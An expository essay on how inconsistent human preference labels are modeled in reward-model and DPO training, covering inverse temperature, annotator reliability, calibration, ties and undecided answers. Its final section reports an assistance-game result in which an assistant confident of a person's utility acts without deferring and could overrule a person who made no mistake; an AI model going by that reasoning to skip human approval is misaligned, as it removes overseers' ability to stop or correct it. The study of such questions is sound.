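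| Goes by the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like them | 2.6% | 39% |

Average regret is low because the learned weights still point in roughly the right direction, which is usually enough to pick a good candidate from five random ones. Worst-case regret is measured on the single decision where the learned rule loses most, and there the order of the first two habits reverses. Someone who goes by their most important feature misleads the learner about how much that feature matters, but it does matter to them, so even the learned rule's bad decisions favor something they value. Coin tosses can cause errors in any direction, including toward features the person hardly cares about.

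It isn't clear which column is more relevant to an assistant. The averages come from candidates drawn at random, and the weights were drawn in a way that usually gives one or two features most of the total, which probably makes serious conflicts less common. But a language model in training produces more and more of whatever the reward model overrates, so its replies could drift toward the cases where the learned weights do worst. The simulations didn't include this stage.

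### What a choice can't show

Wang has a more basic objection to learning values from choices. Suppose someone chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon from the start, found the two incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or found the choice hard at first and then brought themselves to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. The choice is the same in all three cases, so Wang concludes that an AI trained on such choices can't reliably learn what the person values. Similarly, one can't tell from the label "frank" whether the annotator already preferred the frank reply, had no preference, or formed one while reading.

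This seems right for ordinary training data, in which each annotator sees a pair once. It is less clear when an experimenter designs the choices, because slightly improving one option or including easy pairs can rule out some explanations.

A developer might answer that what was going on in the annotators' minds matters little if the assistant behaves well, and that an average regret of 0.5% to 2.6% is a small loss to accept for cheap labels. Wang could reply that the calculation is circular, because regret is the distance from the best option according to the person's true weights, and someone facing incommensurable options has no weights precise enough to define it. Flanigan and Si give their simulated people exact weights even when those people are torn.

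But that reply also helps the developer. If neither the frank nor the gentle reply is better, an assistant that gives the frank one hasn't made a mistake, so there is no loss to count. Wang himself thinks it perfectly appropriate to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona, though not in a choice as grave as the one Sartre's student faced. The more serious danger is in other comparisons. One network scores every reply, so when an annotator arbitrarily picks the frank reply in a hard pair, the scores of other frank replies also rise, including some that the annotator would reject without hesitation. The simulations do capture this, because the learner applies weights estimated from arbitrary answers to decisions in which the person has a clear preference.

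## What do temperature and confidence measure?

Developers usually set β, the inverse temperature, to 1 and leave it out of the formula for a reward model. With β written in, the Bradley–Terry probability is

P(1 chosen over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s₁ − s₂))).

If an annotator picks the frank reply 60% of the time, a score gap of 0.405 with β = 1 fits those choices. A gap of 4.05 with β = 0.1 fits them equally well, because the probability depends only on the product of β and the gap. The annotator's answers to other pairs can't separate β from the gaps either, because doubling every score and halving β leaves every predicted probability the same.

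### A number without a unit

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game can make the same choices as a highly irrational player in a high-stakes one. Similarly, an annotator who cares a lot about how doctors break bad news but judges carelessly can make the same choices as one who cares little but judges carefully.

Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) centres the scores on zero, rescales them so that their root mean square, a measure of their typical size, is 1, and adjusts β to compensate. β then has a meaning only relative to the items in the dataset. Adding a few terrible replies would spread out the raw scores, so the rescaling would squeeze the original replies closer together and β would rise, even though the annotator hadn't changed.

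Values of β from different papers are therefore not comparable. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) simulates human answers with β = 20, using rewards whose weights lie between −1 and 1. In Shejole and colleagues' model, the best possible worker has a β of 1. We can't conclude from these values that the simulated people were twenty times as reliable as that worker.

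Money can provide an outside unit for utility. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people compare outcomes that include known payments. Suppose we offered the prognosis annotator a dollar for picking the gentle reply, and the share of frank answers fell from 60% to 47.6%. The log odds of a frank answer would drop by 0.5, so β would be 0.5 per dollar, and the frank reply's advantage without the payment would be worth 81 cents.

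Paying annotators to choose particular answers would make their labels unsuitable for training a medical assistant. A deeper problem is that the method can misread a torn annotator, for whom an extra dollar is a small improvement that doesn't settle the choice. If the rate fell only to 59%, the same calculation would give a β of 0.04 per dollar and a lead worth almost ten dollars. The analyst would report a large preference obscured by heavy noise, even though the annotator may have no preference.

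### Temperatures that belong to the language model

Users of AI systems are more likely to have met the word "temperature" as a setting for generating text. A language model assigns a number to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the sampling temperature sets how strongly the model favors tokens with higher numbers. If there are only two candidate tokens and their numbers differ by one, the model picks the higher one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. These probabilities follow the same logistic curve, but a developer or user sets this temperature after training. Lowering it makes the assistant's replies less varied, and the setting is unrelated to how sure any annotator was.

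Training has a temperature of its own. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses the symbol β for a number that controls how far training moves an assistant from its starting model, which is the job of the penalty strength λ in the earlier calculations. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, also has a β of this kind. It even appears inside the Bradley–Terry formula, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows:

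P(1 chosen over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

Here Δ is the change that training makes to the assistant's log odds of giving reply 1 instead of reply 2. The developer chooses β, and training finds the Δ that fits the labels. For the prognosis record, the best fit is Δ = 0.405/β. Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of the frank reply by about 3.9 when β = 0.3, 58 when β = 0.1, and 740,000 when β = 0.03. If training fits the labels fully, a low β in DPO produces an assistant whose replies hardly vary, whereas a low β in the choice model describes a person whose answers vary a lot.

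### β as reliability

On the error reading, a person's β measures how reliably their answers follow the correct scores, which everyone shares. Machine-learning researchers call someone who chooses according to the logistic formula "Boltzmann-rational", after a formula from physics in which temperature plays a similar role. They often cite a 2020 paper by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, which used the model to interpret many kinds of human behaviour as evidence about a reward.

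Attempts to estimate reliability from comparisons go back to at least 2013. Shejole and colleagues describe a model from that year, Crowd-BT, in which each worker sometimes answers according to the true scores and sometimes according to those scores reversed. In 2020, Jin and colleagues instead multiplied the gap between two items' scores by a number specific to each worker, in versions of both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V. Shejole and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry version and let this multiplier, β, range from −1 to 1. A β of 1 denotes an ideal annotator, 0 a "spammer" who answers at random, and −1 an adversary who reverses every gap. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats the same multiplier as the annotator's commitment to the work.

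These interpretations suit a platform where some workers click through tasks for the money. But β measures only how closely the answers follow the shared scores. Someone who reads both prognosis replies closely and splits their answers evenly because they are torn gets the same β on that pair as someone who never reads them. Even the "ideal" annotator with β = 1 is inconsistent, and picks the lower-scoring reply four times in ten when the gap is 0.405.

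*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotions, is more careful. It estimates each annotator's reliability separately for each emotional dimension, and describes these estimates as dependent on the task rather than as independent measurements of accuracy.

People also use scales differently. *PEBS* (2026) corrects for raters who stretch or compress a 0-to-100 scale. This habit is visible in their scores but not in comparisons. If two annotators choose between the same pair of options at different rates, we can't tell from that pair alone whether one cares more or the other is noisier.

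### One β for two kinds of pair

If inconsistent choices come from value conflict, β should vary from pair to pair even if the annotator is equally careful throughout. Suppose that in one kind of pair, the first reply is better by 1 point on both honesty and kindness. In the other kind, it is better by 5 on honesty but worse by 3 on kindness. If the two values count equally, the total gap is 2 in both kinds, but suppose the annotator picks the first reply 95% of the time when the values agree and 60% of the time when they conflict.

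β is the log odds divided by the gap. It is ln(0.95/0.05)/2 = 1.47 for the clear pairs and ln(0.60/0.40)/2 = 0.20 for the conflicted pairs. Suppose an analyst fits one β to equal numbers of clear and conflicted pairs.

| Pairs | First reply chosen | β | Prediction with a single β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 1.47 | 77.5% |
| Conflicted | 60% | 0.20 | 77.5% |
| Equal mix | 77.5% | 0.62 | 77.5% |

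The single β is wrong for both kinds of pair. It predicts 22 or 23 choices of the second reply per hundred answers for each kind, but the actual numbers are 5 for the clear pairs and 40 for the conflicted ones.

The single β is also a poor measure of the annotator, because it depends on which pairs they receive. It would have been 0.92 if three quarters of their pairs had been clear, and 0.39 if three quarters had been conflicted. A manager who ranked staff by β would therefore rate an annotator given mostly conflicted pairs as less than half as reliable as one given mostly clear pairs, even if both would answer every question the same way.

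An ordinary reward model can fit any one pair by adjusting the gap between the two scores. With β kept at 1, it can score the clear replies 2.94 apart and the conflicted ones 0.41 apart. Both predictions are then exact, but the conflicted replies look almost equally good. Each reply has only one score, so whether the model can fit all pairs at once depends on how they overlap. The example with the clumsy copy of the frank reply showed how quickly such scores stop fitting.

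Someone who thinks honesty and kindness have no exchange rate should object to the gap of 2 in the conflicted pairs, because it comes from adding 5 and −3. Without an exchange rate, there is no gap to divide by, so β can't be calculated. The objection still leaves room for a weaker claim, that an annotator can choose consistently when the values agree but erratically when they clash, so a low β may reflect a hard choice rather than a careless annotator.

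### Who decides which pairs get a low β?

If each pair had its own free β, any set of scores that put the majority's choice ahead in each pair would fit, because each β could be adjusted to match the observed choice rates. A useful model has to tie β to something observable other than the choices themselves. A 2024 proposal by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan used signs of difficulty, such as the time an annotator spent and the links they clicked.

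Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate how likely a cognitive bias is to explain the annotator's choice. The higher the estimate, the lower the β they give that label. They illustrate such biases with a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who was deeply concerned about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

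The assistants were trained on about 30,000 test cases covering 29 biases, with three biased labels for every correct one. An assistant trained with a fixed β of 1 answered correctly about 1.8% of the time. Adjusting β for each label raised this to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for the model before training. Other fixed values, from 0.1 to 0.9, did no better than 1, as expected if a β shared by every label only rescales the scores.

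A small calculation shows why the adjustment works. Suppose the three biased labels on a question get β = 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.9. The best-fitting gap is then 1.7 in favour of the correct answer, although three of the four labels went against it. With β = 1 throughout, the gap would be 1.1 in favour of the biased answer. At a gap of 1.7, the formula gives the correct label a probability of 82% and a biased one 46%, which add up to 128% rather than 100%. Because β depends on which answer the annotator gave, these numbers reflect a decision about which answers should count and no longer describe how often people give each answer.

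That decision is easy to defend in the Linda puzzle. In the prognosis example, though, a judge that mistook gentleness for squeamishness could give every gentle label a low β and so remove kindness from the scores. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in overruling what people say they prefer. They reply that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That reply covers the Linda puzzle well, but it doesn't justify correcting how anyone balances honesty and kindness. Their results also depend heavily on the judge. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge detected at least 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing.

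He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, set the β in DPO separately for each pair. Three language models rate how large the difference between the replies is and how confident they are that the difference is real and the label justified. They are to give low confidence when a preference is debatable. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × magnitude × confidence.

Multiplying the two ratings loses useful information, because very different pairs can get the same β. The prognosis pair might get 0.9 for magnitude and 0.1 for confidence, since the replies differ greatly and either choice is debatable. Two thank-you notes that differ by a comma might get 0.1 for magnitude and 0.9 for confidence. Both pairs would have a β of 0.054. Flanigan and Si kept two tallies to avoid treating such cases alike.

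In DPO, whether a low β weakens a label's influence on the assistant depends on Δ, because the strength of that influence is β/(1 + e^(βΔ)). At the start of training, when Δ is zero, a pair with β = 0.3 has ten times the influence of one with β = 0.03. When Δ reaches 20, the first pair's influence has almost vanished and the second pair's is about fourteen times stronger. He and colleagues describe a smaller β as keeping the assistant closer to its starting model, which fits the early steps of training better than the final result. On a standard benchmark, corrected for reply length, their method outperformed a single well-tuned β for two of the four assistants they tested.

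### A balance between goals

Swait and Marley (2013), in *Probabilistic choice (models) as a result of balancing multiple goals*, derive β from a model of someone who pursues several goals at once. Economists call β the scale factor and normally treat it as a measure of noise or of unrecorded differences between people. Swait and Marley instead combine the person's goals into a single quantity to maximise, and the logit model, which is Luce's rule, is one special case.

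In a simple version with two replies, the person gives weight w to picking the higher-scoring reply and weight 1 − w to variety. This adds weights to the earlier model of deliberate mixing in which extreme probabilities are costly. If p is the probability of picking reply 1, the result is the same formula with a multiplier:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = [w / (1 − w)](s₁ − s₂),

so β is w/(1 − w). With a gap of 2 and a weight of 0.6 on the higher score, the person picks the better reply 95% of the time. If that weight falls to one sixth, the rate is 60%. Nothing in the calculation is a mistake. The person gives up some score to get some variety, and β is the rate at which they are willing to do it.

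In *Not Just Noise*, Wallin, Swait and Marley (2018) tested the idea by trying to change people's goals. They used a prime, a cue meant to make one goal more prominent, to incline people either to be consistent or to seek variety. The choices supported the idea. They conclude that stochastic choice can reasonably be seen as a balance between exploitation (taking what one already rates highly) and exploration (trying something else). On this view, the scale factor is a property of the decision maker, as tastes are.

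If a cue about goals can alter how variable someone's choices are, β is not simply a fixed measure of competence. But the experiment is also consistent with the error interpretation, because people who have just been thinking about consistency may read more carefully, and fewer slips would also raise β. The experiment also doesn't show that annotators ordinarily seek variety. In the coin experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, most people who noticed repeated questions had tried to answer them the same way.

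The prognosis annotator's conflict is also between honesty and kindness, rather than between variety and a high score. *Individuals' Decisions in the Presence of Multiple Goals* (Dellaert, Swait and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes functional goals, which people try to achieve through a decision, from process goals, which concern how they make it. Honesty and kindness fit the first description, and variety and consistency across repeated answers fit the second. The simple version above combines honesty and kindness into s₁ and s₂ before it balances variety against a high score, and it applies one β to every pair.

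Dellaert and colleagues' broader framework treats functional goals as separate. In their example, someone choosing a dessert wants both to enjoy it and to avoid gaining weight. On most days this person might insist on a minimum of each and pick a fruit salad. On a special evening they might care only about taste and pick a chocolate mousse. The options can influence which goals become active, so someone's choices may be more regular with one set of desserts than with another. This is closer to a β that varies by pair, although it would be more natural to drop β and model the goals.

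### Calibrated to what?

A forecast is calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts "frank" with probability 60% can be calibrated to the annotator's answers without there being a 60% chance that the frank reply is better. Suppose a model gives reply A a 60% chance of being chosen in each of a hundred pairs, and 60% of the annotator's answers favour A. The forecast would be equally good in at least three different situations.

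| What lies behind the answers | Answers within each pair | Pairs in which A is better |
|---|---|---|
| A slight, stable preference for A, with random errors | A 60% of the time | All 100 |
| A clear preference that the model can't predict | Always A in 60 pairs, always B in 40 | 60 |
| Conflict, with neither reply better | A 60% of the time | None |

The forecast equals the chance that A is better only in the middle row. Repeating the questions would identify that row, because the annotator there would never switch answers, but it would not distinguish the other two rows from each other.

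Most work on calibrating reward models uses a different target again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a reward model's scores preserve a ranking but don't correspond to any absolute probability. The usual repair, Platt scaling, passes the score through a logistic function whose slope and offset come from a set of examples with known quality labels. *WildReward* (2026) applies the same technique to the gap between two replies:

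confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × gap + b))).

The slope a plays the same role as β in the choice model, but it measures how often the model picks the reply that a benchmark counts as correct. *WildReward* fitted a and b on half of the benchmark and found that confidence and accuracy differed by less than 3 percentage points on average in the other half. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reduced a similar error from 26.7% to 5.2%, measured against quality labels that GPT-4o and people had verified.

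Those targets are sensible for a sum or a question of fact. But a benchmark that included the prognosis pair would need one reply marked as the winner. If its designers chose the frank reply, a model that gave that reply a 99% chance would look well calibrated. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) avoids this problem by training AI judges to predict the distribution of human answers instead of a single correct one, so its judges should assign 60% to the more popular answer when people split six to four. This describes the answers more faithfully, but it still doesn't show which row of the table produced them.

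Good overall calibration can also hide the failure of a single β. In the equal mix of clear and conflicted pairs, the analyst's model always predicts 77.5%, and the first reply wins 77.5% of the time, so the measured calibration error is zero. Within each kind of pair, however, the error is 17.5 percentage points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns of a related problem with Platt scaling. The right mapping from scores to probabilities may differ between a coding question and a request for creative writing, in which case a single mapping can't be right for both. The mapping can also go out of date, because further training changes the assistant's replies and therefore the spread of scores.

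### What more labels reduce

Suppose the annotator's true rate of choosing the frank reply is q, and a model predicts p. One common measure of a forecast, the Brier score, is the squared difference between p and the answer, where "frank" counts as 1 and "gentle" as 0. Its average is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures the error in the model's estimate of q. If the model estimates q as the share of frank answers among m independent labels, this term averages q(1 − q)/m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. The second term doesn't depend on p or m, so when q is 0.6 it equals 0.24 however many labels the developer buys.

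| Labels on the pair | Typical error in estimating q | Average error from ignorance of q | Average error from varying answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 0.0024 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.000024 | 0.24 |

Statisticians call reducible uncertainty epistemic and the remainder aleatoric, from the Latin for dice. An annotator with a slight preference and frequent random errors can have the same q of 0.6 as one who switches between favoring honesty and favoring kindness and occasionally slips. In both cases the remaining variance, q(1 − q), is 0.24. A method that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty therefore classifies both random error and value conflict as aleatoric, and that name makes people more likely to treat both as chance.

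How much of the 0.24 is irreducible depends on what else the developer records. In the example where honesty was salient 61% of the time, a model given the salient value for each choice would predict "frank" with probability 95.3% or 4.7%, and its unavoidable error would fall from 0.24 to 0.045. The labels alone would never reduce it. Records of sleep might achieve the same reduction for someone whose errors came from fatigue, so deciding between the readings depends on which extra information helps, not just on whether some does.

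Uncertainty about which reply is better is different from uncertainty about the next answer. If the errors are random and symmetric, enough labels will show that the frank reply is better, even though the next answer remains hard to predict. If the annotator is torn, the labels show just as precisely that q is 0.6, but they reveal nothing further about which reply is better. On Levi's account of unresolved conflict, the annotator might still resolve the conflict by thinking about it. The uncertainty would then shrink because the person had changed, and earlier labels would no longer reflect how that person answers.

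### Would a richer noise model be enough?

A defender of random utility models can accept all this and reply that the noise model was too simple. A richer model can make the noise depend on the pair of options if a constant β fails, and can vary the weights on values if those values shift. Bhatia and Loomes provide good evidence for this defence. In their simulations, a model fitted with both preference noise and response noise avoided the bias of models with response noise alone, and its estimates of attitudes to risk were close to the true ones.

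They also show that the same choice rates can imply different attitudes to risk, depending on whether those attitudes vary. Suppose a man chooses a gamble over its average value in cash 53% of the time and a woman does so 47% of the time. If his attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next and hers doesn't, these rates imply that he is, on average, slightly more averse to risk than she is, though he seems to like it more. Anyone who cares about the conflict reading should want models that can detect such differences in variability, and the salient-value model is one such model. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise grant that random utility is often the right way to interpret constructed preferences.

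Suppose a developer fits the salient-value model and it reproduces every choice rate exactly. The model attributes 4.7% of the answers to slips. Few people would object to removing these, which raises the frank reply's share from 60% to 61%. The remaining 39% of answers reflect kindness. The developer could make the assistant always frank because honesty is salient more often, make it frank with 61% of patients, or look for a reply that does reasonably well on both values. The fitted model is compatible with all three policies. Calling the shifting weights "noise" gives an analyst a reason to average them away, but the model's fit doesn't justify doing so.

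The defender might answer, correctly, that no descriptive model can establish what anyone should do, including a model of conflict. Adding a parameter for being torn is therefore not enough to establish the conflict reading. Dellaert and colleagues similarly say of their own proposal that researchers should compare goal-based models with flexible error models, since outperforming a plain logit would convince few people. They add that researchers should also test whether a model predicts the goals people state in their own words. In one study they cite, a goal-based model estimated from choices among hypothetical cameras predicted other people's choices among real cameras markedly better than a standard alternative.

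Such tests can show which considerations influence people's choices. Dellaert and colleagues distinguish predicting choices from recommending a policy, and note that decision-support methods have to start with what the person wants to achieve. Two models may predict "frank" equally well even though in one the gentle answers come from fatigue and in the other from concern for the patient. The developer would have good reason to discount those answers if they came from fatigue, and to look for a kinder way of being honest if they came from concern.

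## How should inconsistent answers be collected and used?

Developers usually have to decide what to do with inconsistent labels before anyone knows what caused them. They can average repeated answers, give less weight to annotators who contradict themselves, let people say they are undecided, or ask about each competing value separately. The first two methods are easiest to justify if the inconsistency is random error, and the last two if it comes from a value conflict.

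### Averaging over repeats

Asking about the same pair of replies repeatedly averages out errors that are random and symmetric, but it may still be a poor use of a labeling budget. With a thousand labels, a developer could ask about a hundred pairs ten times each or a thousand pairs once each. For training a reward model alone, the thousand pairs are probably better. They cover many more kinds of reply, and because the model gives similar replies similar scores, errors on different pairs partly cancel out anyway.

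How the developer combines the repeated answers also matters. Training on all ten answers about the prognosis preserves the six-to-four split. If the developer keeps only the majority label, "frank", the pair looks the same as one where the annotator chose the frank answer every time. If the inconsistency is random error, the majority label is usually right, and only the strength of the preference is lost. If it comes from a value conflict, taking the majority discards the four answers that show the annotator also cares about kindness.

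### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Giving unreliable annotators less weight makes sense if annotators differ mainly in how often they make mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues examined how filtering affects the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random samples of the same size from that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how the annotator rated.

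Annotators with a ratio below the median rated harm about 13 points higher on the 100-point scale than those above it. Removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Filtering therefore makes the verdicts stricter, and an assistant trained on them would presumably refuse more requests.

Carelessness could explain the gap, because someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale will average about 50, well below what most people would give a dangerous request. But the ratio does not measure whether people repeat their answers, and filtering on it can remove careful readers. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about weapons 90, while another gives 10 to a question about the history of gunpowder and 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions. The first has the lower ratio and passes the filter, although the second paid more attention to the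 content of each prompt.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by drawing five annotators at a time and taking the majority verdict. Panels of the more consistent annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent annotators did so on 11. Some prompts are apparently so borderline that keeping either half of the annotators can change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves a reward model.

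They also suggest measuring reliability more directly, from exact repeats, rewordings and changes of order, and multiplying each annotator's influence on training by the result. They would treat someone who agrees with their own earlier answers only about half the time as probably having no attitude, but a torn annotator who tosses a coin would get the same score. They also offer the option of excluding items on which most annotators are inconsistent. On the conflict reading, those are often the items where important values conflict. Without labels on pairs like the prognosis one, the reward model has to score such replies by extrapolating from easier cases.

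### Weighting labels by estimated reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, built a method of this kind, called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), for datasets in which several people judge each pair. It assumes that every comparison has a hidden true preference, which is either for one of the two replies or a tie. Each annotator has a table of the probabilities that they answer "first", "second" or "tie" under each true preference.

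Neither the true preferences nor the tables are known at the start, so the method estimates the preferences from the current tables, updates the tables to fit those estimates, and repeats until both settle. An annotator's reliability is the average of three probabilities: the chance of matching the true preference when it favours the first reply, when it favours the second, and when it is a tie.

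RGPO then drops every pair that it considers a tie and weights the rest by how far the reliable annotators agree. If H is the entropy of their reliability-weighted votes, measured in bits, the weight is

½[tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1],

where λ sets how steeply the weight rises with agreement. With λ at 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, H is 0.97 and the weight is 0.51. The contested pair therefore still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

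Huang and colleagues trained two small language models on two datasets and tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which an AI judge compares their replies with those of an older GPT-4 model. Adding RGPO to DPO on the MultiPref dataset raised Llama 3's win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gain on MultiPref came from adding RGPO to SimPO, a relative of DPO. Qwen 2.5's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 69.1% to 85.4%. Most other results improved by a few points, and a few fell slightly. On the second dataset, SimPO alone cut Llama 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding RGPO brought it back to 25.6%, still below the original model's rate, although the trained model did better than the original after a correction for length.

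Most of the improvement seems to come from choosing which pairs to train on. In the DPO test on Arena-Hard, the reliability estimates alone gave 45.4%, while the weights alone gave 42.5%, less than plain DPO. The method classed 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so it discarded many contested pairs. Simply dropping the pairs that annotators felt least confident about gave 45.2%, about half the improvement.

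This is good evidence that the method raises benchmark scores, but weak evidence about what caused the inconsistency, because the method infers reliability from disagreement between people and never uses one person's repeated answers to the same question. An annotator who always puts kindness first, and never contradicts themselves, will still look unreliable if their colleagues put honesty first. An annotator who never chooses a tie can't match a true tie, so their reliability can't exceed two thirds, however carefully they choose. Huang and colleagues say they intend the hidden preference as a statistical summary, not as a single objectively correct answer, but the training procedure treats departures from it as errors.

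### Letting people say they are undecided

A developer would want to know whether people need an undecided option before offering one. Flanigan and Si reanalysed 20 interviews from a kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, in which each participant talked through three choices between patients. They looked for five signs of indecision: saying the choice was hard, self-correction, going back and forth, hedging, and discomfort with having to choose. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and 8 showed signs on two or more of their three choices. One participant, comparing ten more years for a patient with a dependant and twenty for a patient without, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

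That participant was clearly struggling, but the count of 18 overstates how many people were. The coders counted phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", which people thinking aloud often use even about choices they find easy. The figure of 8 is probably a better guide to how common serious hesitation was.

McElfresh and colleagues gave people an explicit option to say they were undecided, and people used it often. Their 14 kidney scenarios described each patient by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. In nine scenarios the patients differed in only one of these, and the other five involved a trade-off. They also proposed several models of indecision. In Min-δ, a person is undecided when the utilities of the two options are too close together, in Min-U when neither option is attractive enough, and in Max-U when both are very attractive. Flanigan and Si compare the state they call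 indifference to Min-U, and the state they call conflict to a combination of Max-U and Min-δ, because a torn person has strong, nearly balanced reasons for both options.

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry formula to ties much earlier. In 1967 Rao and Kupper added a number θ, at least 1, that acts as a margin the winner has to clear:

P(1 chosen over 2) = v₁ / (v₁ + θv₂).

The chance of the opposite choice has the same form, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If the frank reply has strength 3, the gentle one has strength 2, and θ is 2, the annotator answers "frank" 42.9% of the time, "gentle" 25% and "tie" 32.1%. In 1970 Davidson instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the square root of v₁v₂, which keeps the odds of "frank" to "gentle" at three to two. With a proportionality constant of 1, the probabilities are 40.3%, 26.8% and 32.9%.

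In both formulas, a tie is most likely when the two strengths are equal. Every tie therefore counts as evidence that the options are close in strength, which suits someone choosing between two thank-you notes but not someone torn over the prognosis. Using these models is still better than forcing a choice. Flanigan and Si cite work from 2024 that applied such models to language models and found that ignoring ties makes learning worse.

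AI annotators may not be able to supply this information. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro kidney allocation scenarios, including the 14 from McElfresh and colleagues. The models, which newer ones have since overtaken, rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made them express it more often but did not fully reproduce the human pattern. A developer who replaces human annotators with AI could therefore lose most of the undecided answers without noticing.

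### How much an undecided answer is worth

An undecided answer can be more informative than a forced one because it can limit a value's weight from both sides. Suppose honesty favours the frank reply by 0.9 and kindness favours the gentle one by 0.6, with weights of w on honesty and 1 − w on kindness. If an annotator must choose and makes no errors, "frank" shows only that w is above 0.4. Now suppose the annotator can also answer "torn", and does so whenever the weighted scores, 0.9w and 0.6(1 − w), differ by less than 40% of their sum. "Torn" then shows that w is between 0.22 and 0.61, "frank" that it is at least 0.61, and "gentle" that it is at most 0.22.

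Flanigan and Si measured the benefit in a second simulation, with the same candidates and features as in their simulation of forced choices. One learner received forced choices from an ideal person, who settles every hard case exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts. Another discarded every undecided answer, and two more learned from those answers. The table gives the results when both thresholds are 0.4. Weight error has a maximum of 2, and regret is a share of the utility range, as in the first simulation.

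| What the learner uses | Weight error after 100 questions | Average regret after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of indifference and conflict | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced choices | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Decided answers only | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The learner that used indecision reports needed only about 25 questions to bring its weight error below 0.05, and most studies can ask each person about a few dozen. Discarding undecided answers was worse than forcing ideal choices, because the remaining answers are not a random sample. At thresholds of 0.6, the learner that discarded them still had an error of 0.62 after 100 questions. Ideal forced choices did better than indecision reports only at the highest thresholds, when the simulated people were undecided about almost everything.

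A learner that received the same "undecided" answer for indifference and conflict learned almost as fast as one that could tell them apart. The distinction can still help a developer decide what to do next. If the annotator is indifferent between two replies, the developer can pick the shorter or cheaper one. If the annotator is torn between an honest reply and a kind one, it may be worth looking for a third that is both.

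The benefit might be much smaller with real annotators. Flanigan and Si assume that people report their state accurately apart from some noise, and they warn that people may press "undecided" to avoid the effort of deciding. Their learner also picked each question to be as informative as possible, and undecided answers to randomly chosen questions may reveal less. In the simulation, noise never affects whether a person is indifferent, so every "frank" or "gentle" answer proves that enough was at stake, which no real answer can do. Some of the gain may well disappear without this assumption.

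### An assistant that learns several utilities

Undecided answers may also affect when an assistant should ask before acting. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* using an assistance game, a model in which an assistant tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from the person's choices. The assistant can carry out a new option, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then approves the option or switches the assistant off.

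Suppose the assistant is certain that the new option is 1 unit better, but expects the person to approve it only 60% of the time because of random errors. Acting is worth 1 unit and deferring is worth 0.6 on average, so the assistant acts without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant with no uncertainty about the utility never does best by deferring to someone who makes random errors. If the person makes no errors, an uncertain assistant always does best by deferring. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that learned from 30 noisy choices and kept only its best estimate of the utility never deferred.

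Forcing people to choose between incomparable options is risky. A torn person will sometimes reverse their choice, and Benavoli and colleagues show that an assistant which assumes a single utility will mistake these reversals for errors. That could give it a reason to overrule a person who has made no mistake.

One proposal is to let people keep both options and have the assistant learn more than one utility. The person keeps every option that is best on at least one utility. For example, an option with utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 beats one with 7.25 and 1.79 on both, so the person keeps only the first. When the first option is compared with one with 9.10 and 8.88, each is better on one utility, so the person keeps both. From 100 such choices, a learner that assumed two utilities recovered the order of the options on each utility.

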